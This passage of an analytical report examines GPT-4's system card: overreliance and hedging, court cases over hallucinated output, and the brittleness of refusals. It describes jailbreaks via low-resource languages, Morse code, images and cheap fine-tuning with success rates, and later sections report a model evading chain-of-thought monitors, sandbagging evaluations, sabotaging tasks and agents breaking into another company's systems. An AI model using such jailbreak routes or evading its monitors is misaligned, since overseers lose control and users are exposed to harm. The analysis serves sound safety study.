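In the first row, a hedged answer is exactly as likely to be right as an unhedged one. A user who checks only the hedged answers has to check 50 to find 10 of the 20 errors. In the second row, the same user checks 30 answers and finds 14 errors.

Now suppose the hedging convinces the user that an answer without a caveat is safe. With the second model this belief is reasonable, although 6 of the 70 unhedged answers are still wrong. With the first it is a serious mistake, because 10 of the 50 unhedged answers are wrong and the user has stopped checking them. That user might have been better off with a model that never hedged, because the user would have had no reason to treat any answer as safe. Hedging therefore creates misplaced trust mainly when it is a poor predictor of which answers are wrong.

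GPT-4 may have been closer to the first model on the subjects where mistakes matter most. OpenAI's rubric for medical and legal questions, described in the previous section, required a disclaimer and conditional wording whether or not the advice was correct. A model that has learned this rule will hedge because a question is about medicine, so its caveats would do little to separate good medical advice from bad.

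OpenAI also wrote that users might become less attentive to the model's hedging and refusals over time. This is plausible if most of the hedged answers they check turn out to be right. Users could still think of the model as careful after they have stopped reading its warnings.

This makes OpenAI's suggestion coherent, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs. OpenAI published no details of its early studies, not even how many people took part or how it measured trust, and it worded the finding cautiously. A convincing test would show people the same answers with and without caveats and record how often they accept the wrong ones. It would also have to run long enough to show whether trust builds up. Caveats could make people more careful in a single session but lead to the overreliance that worried OpenAI after weeks of use.

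### What OpenAI asked of developers

OpenAI wrote that reducing overreliance depends especially on the companies that build products on its models. It recommended that they give users detailed documentation of what the system can and can't do, guidance on getting the best performance from it, and an explanation of why users need to evaluate its answers critically. OpenAI also urged them to avoid misleading claims, such as that the system is human, and to consider how changes in its style or apparent personality might affect people.

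The consultants' experiment casts doubt on one of these recommendations. Some consultants took a course on getting the best performance from GPT-4. On the shoe tasks, the course raised quality slightly more than GPT-4 alone. On the brand problem, consultants who had taken it were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 without the course. This difference could be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the course had no effect. But instruction in using a tool well could plausibly make people more confident in it, so developers shouldn't assume that such guidance also teaches users when to doubt the answer.

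### Whether warnings work

No warning had reached Schwartz, for example. He said in an affidavit, quoted by the trade publication Legal Dive, that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before and "was unaware of the possibility that its contents could be false". One of OpenAI's lawyers had said in a webinar that ChatGPT could be a helpful starting point for legal research but sometimes produced inaccurate information.

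The judge in *Mata* fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges to whom ChatGPT had attributed the fake decisions. Newspapers covered the story widely, so other lawyers had reason to know of the risk. Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" other professionals against the same mistake, but two years later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observed that the problem had persisted despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

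The warnings may have had some effect. Far more lawyers used AI in 2025 than in 2023, so the number of fake citations could have risen even if each lawyer had become more careful. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, so we can't calculate a rate. The record does show that warnings weren't enough, even for people with professional training, a duty to check and the risk of a fine. In cases where the database gives a figure, Vaquill puts the median amount American lawyers had to pay at $3,000, which may be too little to change a busy firm's habits.

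The table on hedging suggests one reason general warnings are weak. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes appears with every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If the model is right 80% of the time, an answer with the notice is 80% likely to be right. Checking everything would catch the errors, but it would take much of the time people hoped to save.

### The disclaimers in Walters v. OpenAI

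A Georgia court considered OpenAI's warnings in a defamation case it decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money, and Walters sued OpenAI.

Riehl didn't fall for the error, perhaps because of the warnings. He knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT's replies also included warnings that it couldn't open the link he had sent and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Unlike a general disclaimer, these warnings gave him a reason to doubt this particular answer. He was also on the foundation's board, so he was unusually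 well placed to recognise a false story about it.

The court ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact, because of the disclaimers and other warnings. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, also mentions Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the output. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

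Walters had objected that disclaimers shouldn't excuse false accusations. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" and then repeats the rumour. The comparison has some force, since people often believe gossip despite such a preface. But the court did not have to decide whether disclaimers excuse false accusations in general, because the reader in this case had not believed the accusation.

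Walters also argued that OpenAI had been negligent in releasing ChatGPT when it knew the program would hallucinate. The court answered that knowing that mistakes are possible isn't negligence, and that his standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. On this reasoning, a company that admits in a system card that its model makes things up isn't negligent merely for releasing it. A ruling the other way would have given developers a reason to disclose less in their system cards.

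Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the claim so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. He noted that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. That would be a strange result for a reader like Schwartz, who believed ChatGPT's answers. The court asked how a reasonable person who had received the warnings would read the answer, so a disclaimer can protect the company in court even if most users have stopped reading it. OpenAI had suggested in the card that users might pay less attention to the model's cautions over time.

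## Why trained refusals were called brittle

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI called its models "still quite brittle" after RLHF. A trained refusal is brittle if it holds in ordinary testing but fails after a small change to the request, such as asking in another language, or to the model, through further training.

Brittleness is a weakness in the model itself, so safeguards that worked in the tests may fail even when nobody is attacking it. A user may lose them by asking a question in her own language, and a company may lose them by training the model on its customer-service records. Many jailbreaks depend on exploiting the same weakness deliberately.

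OpenAI gave two reasons for the problem. One was the vague instructions to raters described earlier. The other, given in the card's conclusion, was that training can change how the model behaves, but the original model's capabilities, including the potential to produce harmful content, "remain latent". OpenAI's exam results fit this explanation. On multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it.

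Both reasons have testable consequences. Gaps in the instructions should make refusals fail on inputs unlike those the raters saw. Because the capabilities remain latent in the model, a little further training should bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

### Languages other than English

OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the card that it had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from an American point of view. Most of the text in GPT-4's main training and safety training was also in English. OpenAI had some evidence that the measures carried over to other languages, but it said they had "not been robustly tested" there.

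*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers machine-translated 520 harmful requests from English into twelve languages, sent them to the model without any jailbreak prompt, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand.

| Language of the request | Requests that obtained forbidden content |
| --- | --- |
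| English | 1.0% |
| Any of four languages with plenty of data | 11.0% |
| Any of four languages with a moderate amount of data | 21.9% |
| Any of four languages with little data | 79.0% |

The last three rows count a request as successful if it worked in at least one of the four languages, so they describe an attacker who tries them all. Someone who speaks only one of the languages would see a lower rate. In the group with little data, the rates for individual languages ranged from 16% to 53%.

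If GPT-4's refusals had failed on the same requests in all four languages, the combined rate would have been only 53%. If the failures had been independent, it would have been about 84% (1 − 0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84). The actual rate was 79%, much closer to the figure for independent failures. Whether GPT-4 refused a request therefore depended heavily on which of these languages it was in, as one would expect if its refusals were brittle.

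The lower rates within this group aren't reassuring. In one language, 29% of the requests obtained forbidden content, GPT-4 refused fewer than 5%, and the remaining 67% got unclear answers. In those answers, GPT-4 often wrote nonsense, misread the request, or only identified the language and translated the text into English. Its poor command of the language limited the harm more than its refusals did, as with GPT-3.5 and encoded requests.

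Yong and colleagues saw the result as another case of mismatched generalization. They showed that translation worked but couldn't explain why, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages. They also noticed that the harmful answers were less detailed than those the AIM jailbreak produced in English, where it succeeded on 56% of the same requests.

Encoding the requests in Base64 produced forbidden content for only 0.2% of them, compared with 34% when Wei and colleagues tested an earlier version of GPT-4. The two tests used different requests, but a gap this large suggests that OpenAI had by then fixed the Base64 weakness but not the one involving translated requests.

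OpenAI's footnote was right about where the safeguards were untested, but as an example of a likely error, OpenAI warned that they might be too strict and mistake harmless text from another culture for hate speech. Yong and colleagues instead found that GPT-4 was too lenient. They tested only one version of GPT-4, in 2023, so their results can't show how current models handle the same languages.

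### Requests in Morse code

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found the Morse code problem that OpenAI added to the edited copy of the card. GPT-4 sometimes accepted an image request in Morse code that it refused in English, and passed it to DALL-E 3. OpenAI described this as an inconsistency in refusals and thanked Jones by name, but didn't publish how often it happened. *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports people who raise concerns about AI, reports that Jones replied that OpenAI had taken his feedback on board.

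Morse code changes how a request is written but not what it means, so using it to get past a refusal is a clear example of brittleness. It is also a jailbreak, since hardly anyone writes to a chatbot in Morse code for innocent reasons. Once OpenAI connected the model to an image generator, users could also exploit the gap Boaz Barak had described for text to produce forbidden images.

Jones is better known for complaining about violent and sexualised pictures from Microsoft's Copilot Designer, which also used DALL-E 3. AIWI reports that Copilot Designer often produced such pictures in response to harmless requests. According to Fortune (2024), Jones said ChatGPT users wouldn't get the same results because OpenAI and Microsoft had put different safeguards around the image model. The Copilot complaint is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's refusals, while the Morse code case concerns them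 directly.

### Images as another way in

OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a separate card on image input, on 25 September 2023 as it prepared to release the feature widely. The card describes images as a possible way around safeguards built for text. A user could send a forbidden request as a photo or image of the text, or replace a key word with a picture, such as a knife in place of "kill".

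OpenAI tested whether images could bypass the model's refusals by turning known text jailbreaks into screenshots and replacing words in its existing safety tests with pictures. An early version of the model complied with a screenshot jailbreak that the launch version refused. After OpenAI added training examples that combined text and images, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

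OpenAI didn't rely on that training alone. Another program reads any text in an uploaded image and passes it to the classifiers that check ordinary messages. On a set of forbidden text requests presented as screenshots, OpenAI reached its internal target of a 100% refusal rate only by combining the trained model with a separate refusal system. A perfect score on converted versions of known requests is weak evidence of how the combination would handle new ones, but the use of a separate system shows that OpenAI expected trained refusals to miss some requests.

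The outside testers found that some refusals failed even without a jailbreak. The model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it might comply when the user gave a lesser-known name or a symbol. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures when the user provided their picture but not their name. The refusals seem to have depended partly on familiar words rather than on what the user was asking for.

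OpenAI left images out of the first card. I think it handled this fairly responsibly, because it tested image inputs with selected users for six months and published the remaining faults before the wide release.

### An outside tester in 2022

Nearly all the evidence on GPT-4's safety before launch comes from OpenAI. One exception is Nathan Labenz's account in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. Labenz, who ran a company that used OpenAI's models, received early access to GPT-4 in August 2022 and joined the group of outside testers. He says he tested it 80 hours a week for two months.

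GPT-4-early did whatever Labenz, one of the testers, asked, as the system card also shows. Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse every category of unsafe request. Labenz asked it directly how to kill as many people as possible, and it still answered. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch because the benefits outweighed the harm, but that the company was nowhere near having the model under control.

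OpenAI had months left to fix this, and it fixed the crudest failures. The system card uses a very similar question to show how GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch differed. Labenz thought the safeguards on ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched with GPT-3.5 weeks after his testing ended, were far better than those he had seen.

He later reported that a prompt he had used to make GPT-4 play a con artist and trick a person into revealing information worked on every version of the model until GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in November 2023. GPT-4 Turbo refused the original wording, he said, but a subtler prompt still worked without any special jailbreak technique. If his account is right, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse a blatant form of the request but not subtler requests for the same task.

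Labenz's account describes one person's informal tests, and he published no success rates. He may also have had a grievance, because OpenAI removed him from the testing group after he discussed his concerns with a board member. According to 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast, he went public on 22 November, during the dispute over the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive. But he praises much of what OpenAI did afterwards, and his description of weak early safeguards matches OpenAI's own examples.

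### A little further training

The card also excluded fine-tuning by customers. OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and soon gave some researchers access to GPT-4 fine-tuning.

In the card, OpenAI advised developers to allow for fine-tuning in their safety tests, because fine-tuning could suddenly make a model more capable. It didn't warn that customers could use fine-tuning to remove refusals. The remark about latent capabilities points to that danger, though, since further training might remove a behaviour that OpenAI had trained into the model.

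In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested it with 330 harmful requests, and counted the answers that a GPT-4 grader gave the worst possible score. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 59 requests and labelled the answers themselves.

| Model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
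| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples with no openly harmful text | 0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly, another such set | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The rates before training differ partly because Qi and colleagues used a different system message with each set. Zhan and colleagues also counted answers that gave harmful information along with a warning, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others.

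The training used ten examples and cost less than $0.20, whereas developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training. Qi and colleagues concluded that current methods make "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating their whole procedure on GPT-4 would cost under $245.

Attackers had designed the first two sets in the table to remove refusals, but Alpaca and Dolly are the kind of data an honest customer might use. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer roughly five times as often as before. This fits the definition of brittleness better than the attacks do, because the customer isn't trying to change the model's safety and may never check whether it has changed. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget part of its earlier training, or that training it to be more helpful may weaken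 its refusals.

The GPT-4 experiment is the best evidence for OpenAI's remark about latent capabilities. Zhan and colleagues used a weaker model to write the training answers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned much dangerous knowledge from them. Its general abilities also changed little, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 82.0% to 81.3%. The training apparently made GPT-4 refuse less often without changing its knowledge much.

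The 94.9% figure probably overstates how completely the refusals disappeared, because the test requests came from the same two collections as the training requests. On 16 more demanding requests that the researchers wrote separately, the fine-tuned model answered 10 and initially refused 6. The researchers got answers to those 6 only by adding earlier turns to the conversation, a step that had no effect on the original GPT-4.

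### What OpenAI changed in the service

OpenAI already screened customers' training data when Qi and colleagues ran their experiments, but the screening didn't flag any of their 100 openly harmful examples. When they tried a GPT-4 grader on the same examples, it flagged all of them, so a stricter filter was possible.

Zhan and colleagues worked with OpenAI. After they reported their results, OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts, though the researchers' own training examples still got through. By December, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) found that the filter blocked its harmful data sets for GPT-4. OpenAI had also limited the waiting list for GPT-4 fine-tuning to customers who had already fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Labenz considered a smart precaution.

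These changes made the crudest attack harder, but fine-tuning on harmless data could still make the model harmful, because a filter had nothing to catch. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reports that harmless data sets passed the filter and raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Qi and colleagues tested another remedy, mixing examples of refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to 100 harmful examples reduced harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Testing each model after fine-tuning would catch accidental damage but is less reliable against an attacker, because the researchers produced a model that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests but to 63.3% when the request contained a secret phrase.

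### The first few words of an answer

Why would ten examples be enough to undo so much work? *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on those before it:

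P(answer) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose that safety training reduces the chance that a model opens with the first words of a harmful answer from 90% to 1%, but that the model still completes the answer 90% of the time once those words are there. It then produces the harmful answer in 0.9% of cases and looks very safe. If something else supplies the opening, the rate rises to 90%. Further training could undo the safety training just by restoring the probability of the first few words, which may take very little data.

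The hypothesis also explains why the cheerful opening in Wei and colleagues' test worked on GPT-4, but the direct evidence comes from open models. The 2024 paper used Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with and without safety training, chosen as the closest to the technology in commercial models. It also proposed a fine-tuning method that protects the opening tokens from change.

Later work suggests that safety training acts mainly, but not only, on the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Under a standard method, the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 on the paper's scale, so some effect remained well into the answer. A method that trains the model in stages raised the average to 9.0. Models trained this way were also more resistant to attacks that supply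 the start of the answer, as the hypothesis predicts.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when the markers that normally open a model's turn were inserted into the middle of a harmful answer, the model's internal state at those markers clearly distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and did so more clearly as the answer went on. The distinction was much weaker at the words the model had written itself. A model can therefore have usable information that its answer is harmful and still continue writing it. Developers may be able to make refusals less brittle by using that information.

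The hypothesis doesn't easily explain the failures in other languages. When a model answers a translated request, the refusal is already missing at the first word, so protecting the later words wouldn't address the cause. Refusals can evidently be too narrow, covering too few kinds of request, as well as too shallow.

### Could "brittle" have been wrong?

A critic could object that "brittle in some cases" is too vague to deserve credit as a prediction. The phrase would describe a model that failed once a year as well as one that failed every hour, and no test could have refuted it.

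That criticism is fair of the word "brittle" alone, but less so of the reasons OpenAI gave. Its explanation would have been weakened if GPT-4 had refused just as reliably in every language it understood, or if hundreds of harmful examples had had no effect on it. The evidence contradicted both possibilities. But OpenAI did not convey the size of the problem. Nobody could have guessed from the system card whether translation would raise the rate of forbidden answers to 2% or 79%.

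A measurable version could define brittleness as

rate of forbidden answers after a change − rate before it,

where the change leaves the meaning of the request alone. In Yong and colleagues' test, this comes to 52 percentage points for the worst language and less than 2 for Mandarin. Developers would have to choose the changes before testing, keep some of them out of the training data, and report the worst result as well as the average. They would also have to count unclear answers separately, so that a model doesn't score well because it can't read the request, and translate harmless requests too, to catch over-refusal.

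The equivalent measure for further training is the smallest number of examples that pushes the rate of harmful answers above a fixed level, such as 50%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that number was ten or fewer. With measures like these, OpenAI could have claimed in March 2023 that translating a request into any language GPT-4 understood would raise the rate of harmful answers by no more than five percentage points. Yong and colleagues would have refuted that claim by October.

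## The dependence on usage policies, monitoring and developers

OpenAI never claimed that trained refusals alone made GPT-4 safe enough to release. Its argument for adding other safeguards runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety training makes harmful output less likely, but the model keeps the ability to produce it.
2. Some inputs still elicit that output.
3. As models become more capable, each failure can do more harm, so OpenAI can tolerate fewer failures.
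4. OpenAI therefore needs other safeguards to catch what the training misses.

The tests of GPT-4 in the previous sections bear out the first two steps. The third is a matter of multiplication:

expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

If a later model attracts ten times as many attempts at misuse and each success does ten times as much harm, the share that succeed has to fall to a hundredth of what it was to keep the expected harm the same. OpenAI made this point without giving figures in the system card's conclusion, writing that it would become "critical to achieve extremely high degrees of reliability".

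The fourth step assumes that adding safeguards is enough when training isn't reliable. OpenAI could also hold the model back or give it to fewer people. Safeguards are enough only if they catch most of what gets past the training, and in March 2023 OpenAI gave no figure for how much they catch.

### The safeguards of March 2023

| Safeguard | How it worked | What it depended on |
| --- | --- | --- |
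| Usage policies | Banned certain uses, such as offering legal or health advice | People obeying, or OpenAI noticing that they hadn't |
| Automated classifiers | Flagged text that might break the policies | Good definitions and training examples |
| Human reviewers | Checked the classifiers and studied how people used the models | Seeing the right conversations |
| Warnings, suspensions and bans | Penalised users who repeatedly sent forbidden requests | Recognising a user who came back |
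| Moderation API | Let developers run OpenAI's classifiers in their own products | Developers choosing to use it |

The word "repeatedly" in the fourth row matters. Suppose OpenAI notices one in five forbidden requests and bans a user after noticing three. On average, that user sends 15 forbidden requests before the ban (3 / 0.2). That would hinder a spammer who needs thousands of messages, but someone with a single dangerous question would probably not be caught. Only a safeguard that blocks the answer immediately would stop that person.

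OpenAI also planned to update the model using what it found through monitoring, including any hostile system messages it detected while still admitting developers from the waiting list. The waiting list was therefore a safeguard too, because it gave OpenAI time to find new attacks while few people could use them.

### How much a second safeguard adds

Suppose a trained refusal misses 10% of attacks and a classifier also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the same attacks defeat both, 10% still get through and the classifier has added nothing. In general:

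share that gets through = share that beats the refusal × share of those that also beat the classifier

A developer has to test the classifier on attacks that have already beaten the model. If 10% of attacks beat the model and the classifier misses 10% of all attacks, simply multiplying the two rates gives 1% getting through both. But if the classifier misses 40% of the attacks that beat the model, 4% get through.

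OpenAI's 2023 safeguards probably shared some weaknesses. OpenAI had built and tested them mostly in English, and it used GPT-4 to help define the classifiers' categories and label their training examples. A request in a language that GPT-4 handled badly could plausibly have gotten past both the model's refusal training and the classifier. This is an inference from how OpenAI built the safeguards, since it published no test of the two together.

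Safeguards that examine different things should be less likely to fail together. Clever wording may get past both the model and a classifier that reads the same text, but it doesn't hide that an account has spent a month writing love letters to hundreds of strangers. Monitoring also gives attackers less feedback than refusals do. They can see at once whether the model has refused and try again, but they may not learn that they were being monitored until they lose the account.

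### What OpenAI's enforcement caught

OpenAI has reported publicly on misuse of its models since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025. The table describes five cases from 2026. The first three come from OpenAI's February update, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The other two come from a report of 8 October, covered in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* and KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

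| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | What the operation did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romance scam, very likely from Cambodia | Adverts, messages, translation, daily reports on victims | Probably defrauded hundreds of people a month |
| Fake law firms, very likely from Cambodia | Translation, imitating a lawyer's style, forged membership cards | Charged fraud victims to "recover" their money |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | Editing status reports | Described harassing critics with thousands of fake accounts |
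| Russian front organisations in Latin America | Mostly reports to superiors | Tricked local people into working for a fake think tank |
| Iranian fake journalists | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | Placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

Apart from the forged cards, few of the uses in the middle column would require a jailbreak. Translating a message or tidying up a status report looks harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse. Only someone who looks at the whole account can see that the messages belong to a scam. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would translate a scammer's messages, which makes this a better argument for monitoring than the one in the technical report, where OpenAI recommended it because jailbreaks remained.

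The reports provide little evidence about the weakness OpenAI had admitted. They show that investigators can find organised groups that have used ChatGPT for months, but they don't show how often monitoring catches someone who has just jailbroken the model.

### Objections to relying on enforcement

Monitoring often stops misuse only after it has done harm. By the time OpenAI banned the accounts in the romance scam, the scammers had probably been defrauding hundreds of people a month. CNA reports that the Iranian operation's articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operation ran for more than a year.

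Late action still helps when harm accumulates. If a scam would have run for a year at a steady rate and OpenAI ends it after three months, three quarters of the potential victims are spared. Late action doesn't help when a single answer can cause irreversible harm, as working instructions for a weapon can. Preventing that kind of harm depends almost entirely on training and on classifiers that block answers.

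A second difficulty is that OpenAI can ban only people it can recognise. Some users who appeared to be in China connected through VPNs, which conceal a user's location, while asking for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings. OpenAI's October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned after being banned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

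OpenAI can act without knowing a person's name, though, because it can link accounts by their behaviour. In a case from August 2026, it banned scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Setting up new accounts again and again takes a criminal time and money.

Neither measure can stop someone who can use another model. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The refusal and the monitoring both worked, but status reports that the same user later brought to ChatGPT for editing suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI also found that the people behind the wider effort ran AI models on their own computers, where no outside company can monitor them.

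Developers may not do their part either. Some are careless, and OpenAI could only offer them the Moderation API and the advice on overreliance described earlier. Others defraud users themselves, and a usage policy that relies on developers to protect users doesn't work against them. One of the customers OpenAI banned over the romance scam was using the API, and the scam's adverts led to a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist.

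OpenAI can watch API traffic itself, and evidently did in this case, but it sees less of the context than an honest developer does. For example, a flirtatious receptionist could be a character in a game, and the text of the conversation may not show whether anyone is losing money.

### What the threat reports leave unknown

The reports list only what OpenAI found, so they can't show how much it missed. It had reported 40 such networks by October 2025, which would imply a total of about 44 if it catches 90% of them, or 400 if it catches 10%. A longer list in the next report could mean more abuse, better detection or a decision to publish more cases. CNA notes that the October 2026 report doesn't give the number of accounts involved.

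The groups that OpenAI catches are probably also more careless than the rest. One person in the romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation. The Russian operators gave themselves away partly by having ChatGPT write their reports to superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that they had been looking for a way to do less work and that "it helped get them caught". A disciplined group that used ChatGPT only for translation would be much harder to notice.

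The same internal reports are unreliable evidence of how much harm was done. Operators have reason to exaggerate to their bosses, and the Russian group asked ChatGPT to find incidents it could claim credit for but had not been involved in. OpenAI could confirm some claims from public evidence. It rated this operation five on a scale of impact, the second-highest level and the highest it had given any operation, because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it publicly.

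It is also unclear how much AI contributed. In February 2026, OpenAI compared social media posts that one operation had generated in the same batch and found that some got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more than the text. If so, a ban removes a convenient tool but leaves the operation with its most valuable assets, the popular accounts.

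OpenAI said in October 2025 that it saw no evidence of hackers getting novel offensive capabilities from its models, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). That statement covered only the attackers OpenAI had detected and the models of the time. Within a year, OpenAI had a model that it could no longer assume offered only routine help.

### Limited access to GPT-6 Astra

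OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. It was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

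OpenAI responded partly by limiting the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version helps with defensive work such as security code review but blocks the creation of exploits. OpenAI planned to let trusted users in its Daybreak programme do more advanced work later.

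Such a limit applies before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on catching each bad request. In 2023, OpenAI's waiting list restricted how many developers could use GPT-4, but they all got much the same model. What Astra will do depends on who is asking. The weak point is now the choice of trusted people, since one of them could misuse their access or have their account stolen.

Refusals now also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests with both good and bad uses when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk. This could ease the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, because if OpenAI flags the right people, Astra can be strict with them and lenient with everyone else. But the stricter refusals won't apply to a dangerous user whom OpenAI fails to flag.

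### Monitoring the model itself

In 2023, OpenAI monitored how people used GPT-4. By 2026 it also had to monitor what its models did on their own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited use. In the same month, July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

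For Astra, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost". OpenAI still described training the model to behave well as "the primary lever" and monitoring as an additional layer. It also reported that training had improved, with Astra more resistant to jailbreaks and prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

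OpenAI admitted in the same document that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Its monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without being caught. OpenAI stressed that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

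This complicates another OpenAI result. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags can mean better behaviour or worse detection. If monitoring detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half the flags while behaving just as badly. Astra also did better on other alignment tests, so better behaviour probably explains at least part of the drop in flags.

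It also creates a problem for OpenAI's original argument. OpenAI wanted layers because more capable models need more reliable safeguards, but here a more capable model made one of the layers less reliable.

### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which other safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

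To make a safety case for GPT-4, OpenAI would have needed to do more than list safeguards. It would have had to defend the assumption missing from its 2023 argument by estimating how many attacks would get past the refusals and how many of those would also get past the classifiers and monitoring, and by explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

OpenAI's training guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend, for example, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, having models attack the sandboxes (closed test environments) that contain them, and running a live monitor that can pause training automatically. These measures protect against a model that misbehaves during training, but an outsider couldn't use them to judge whether it was safe to sell the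 finished model to the public.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted the measures would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a large improvement.

### Late 2026

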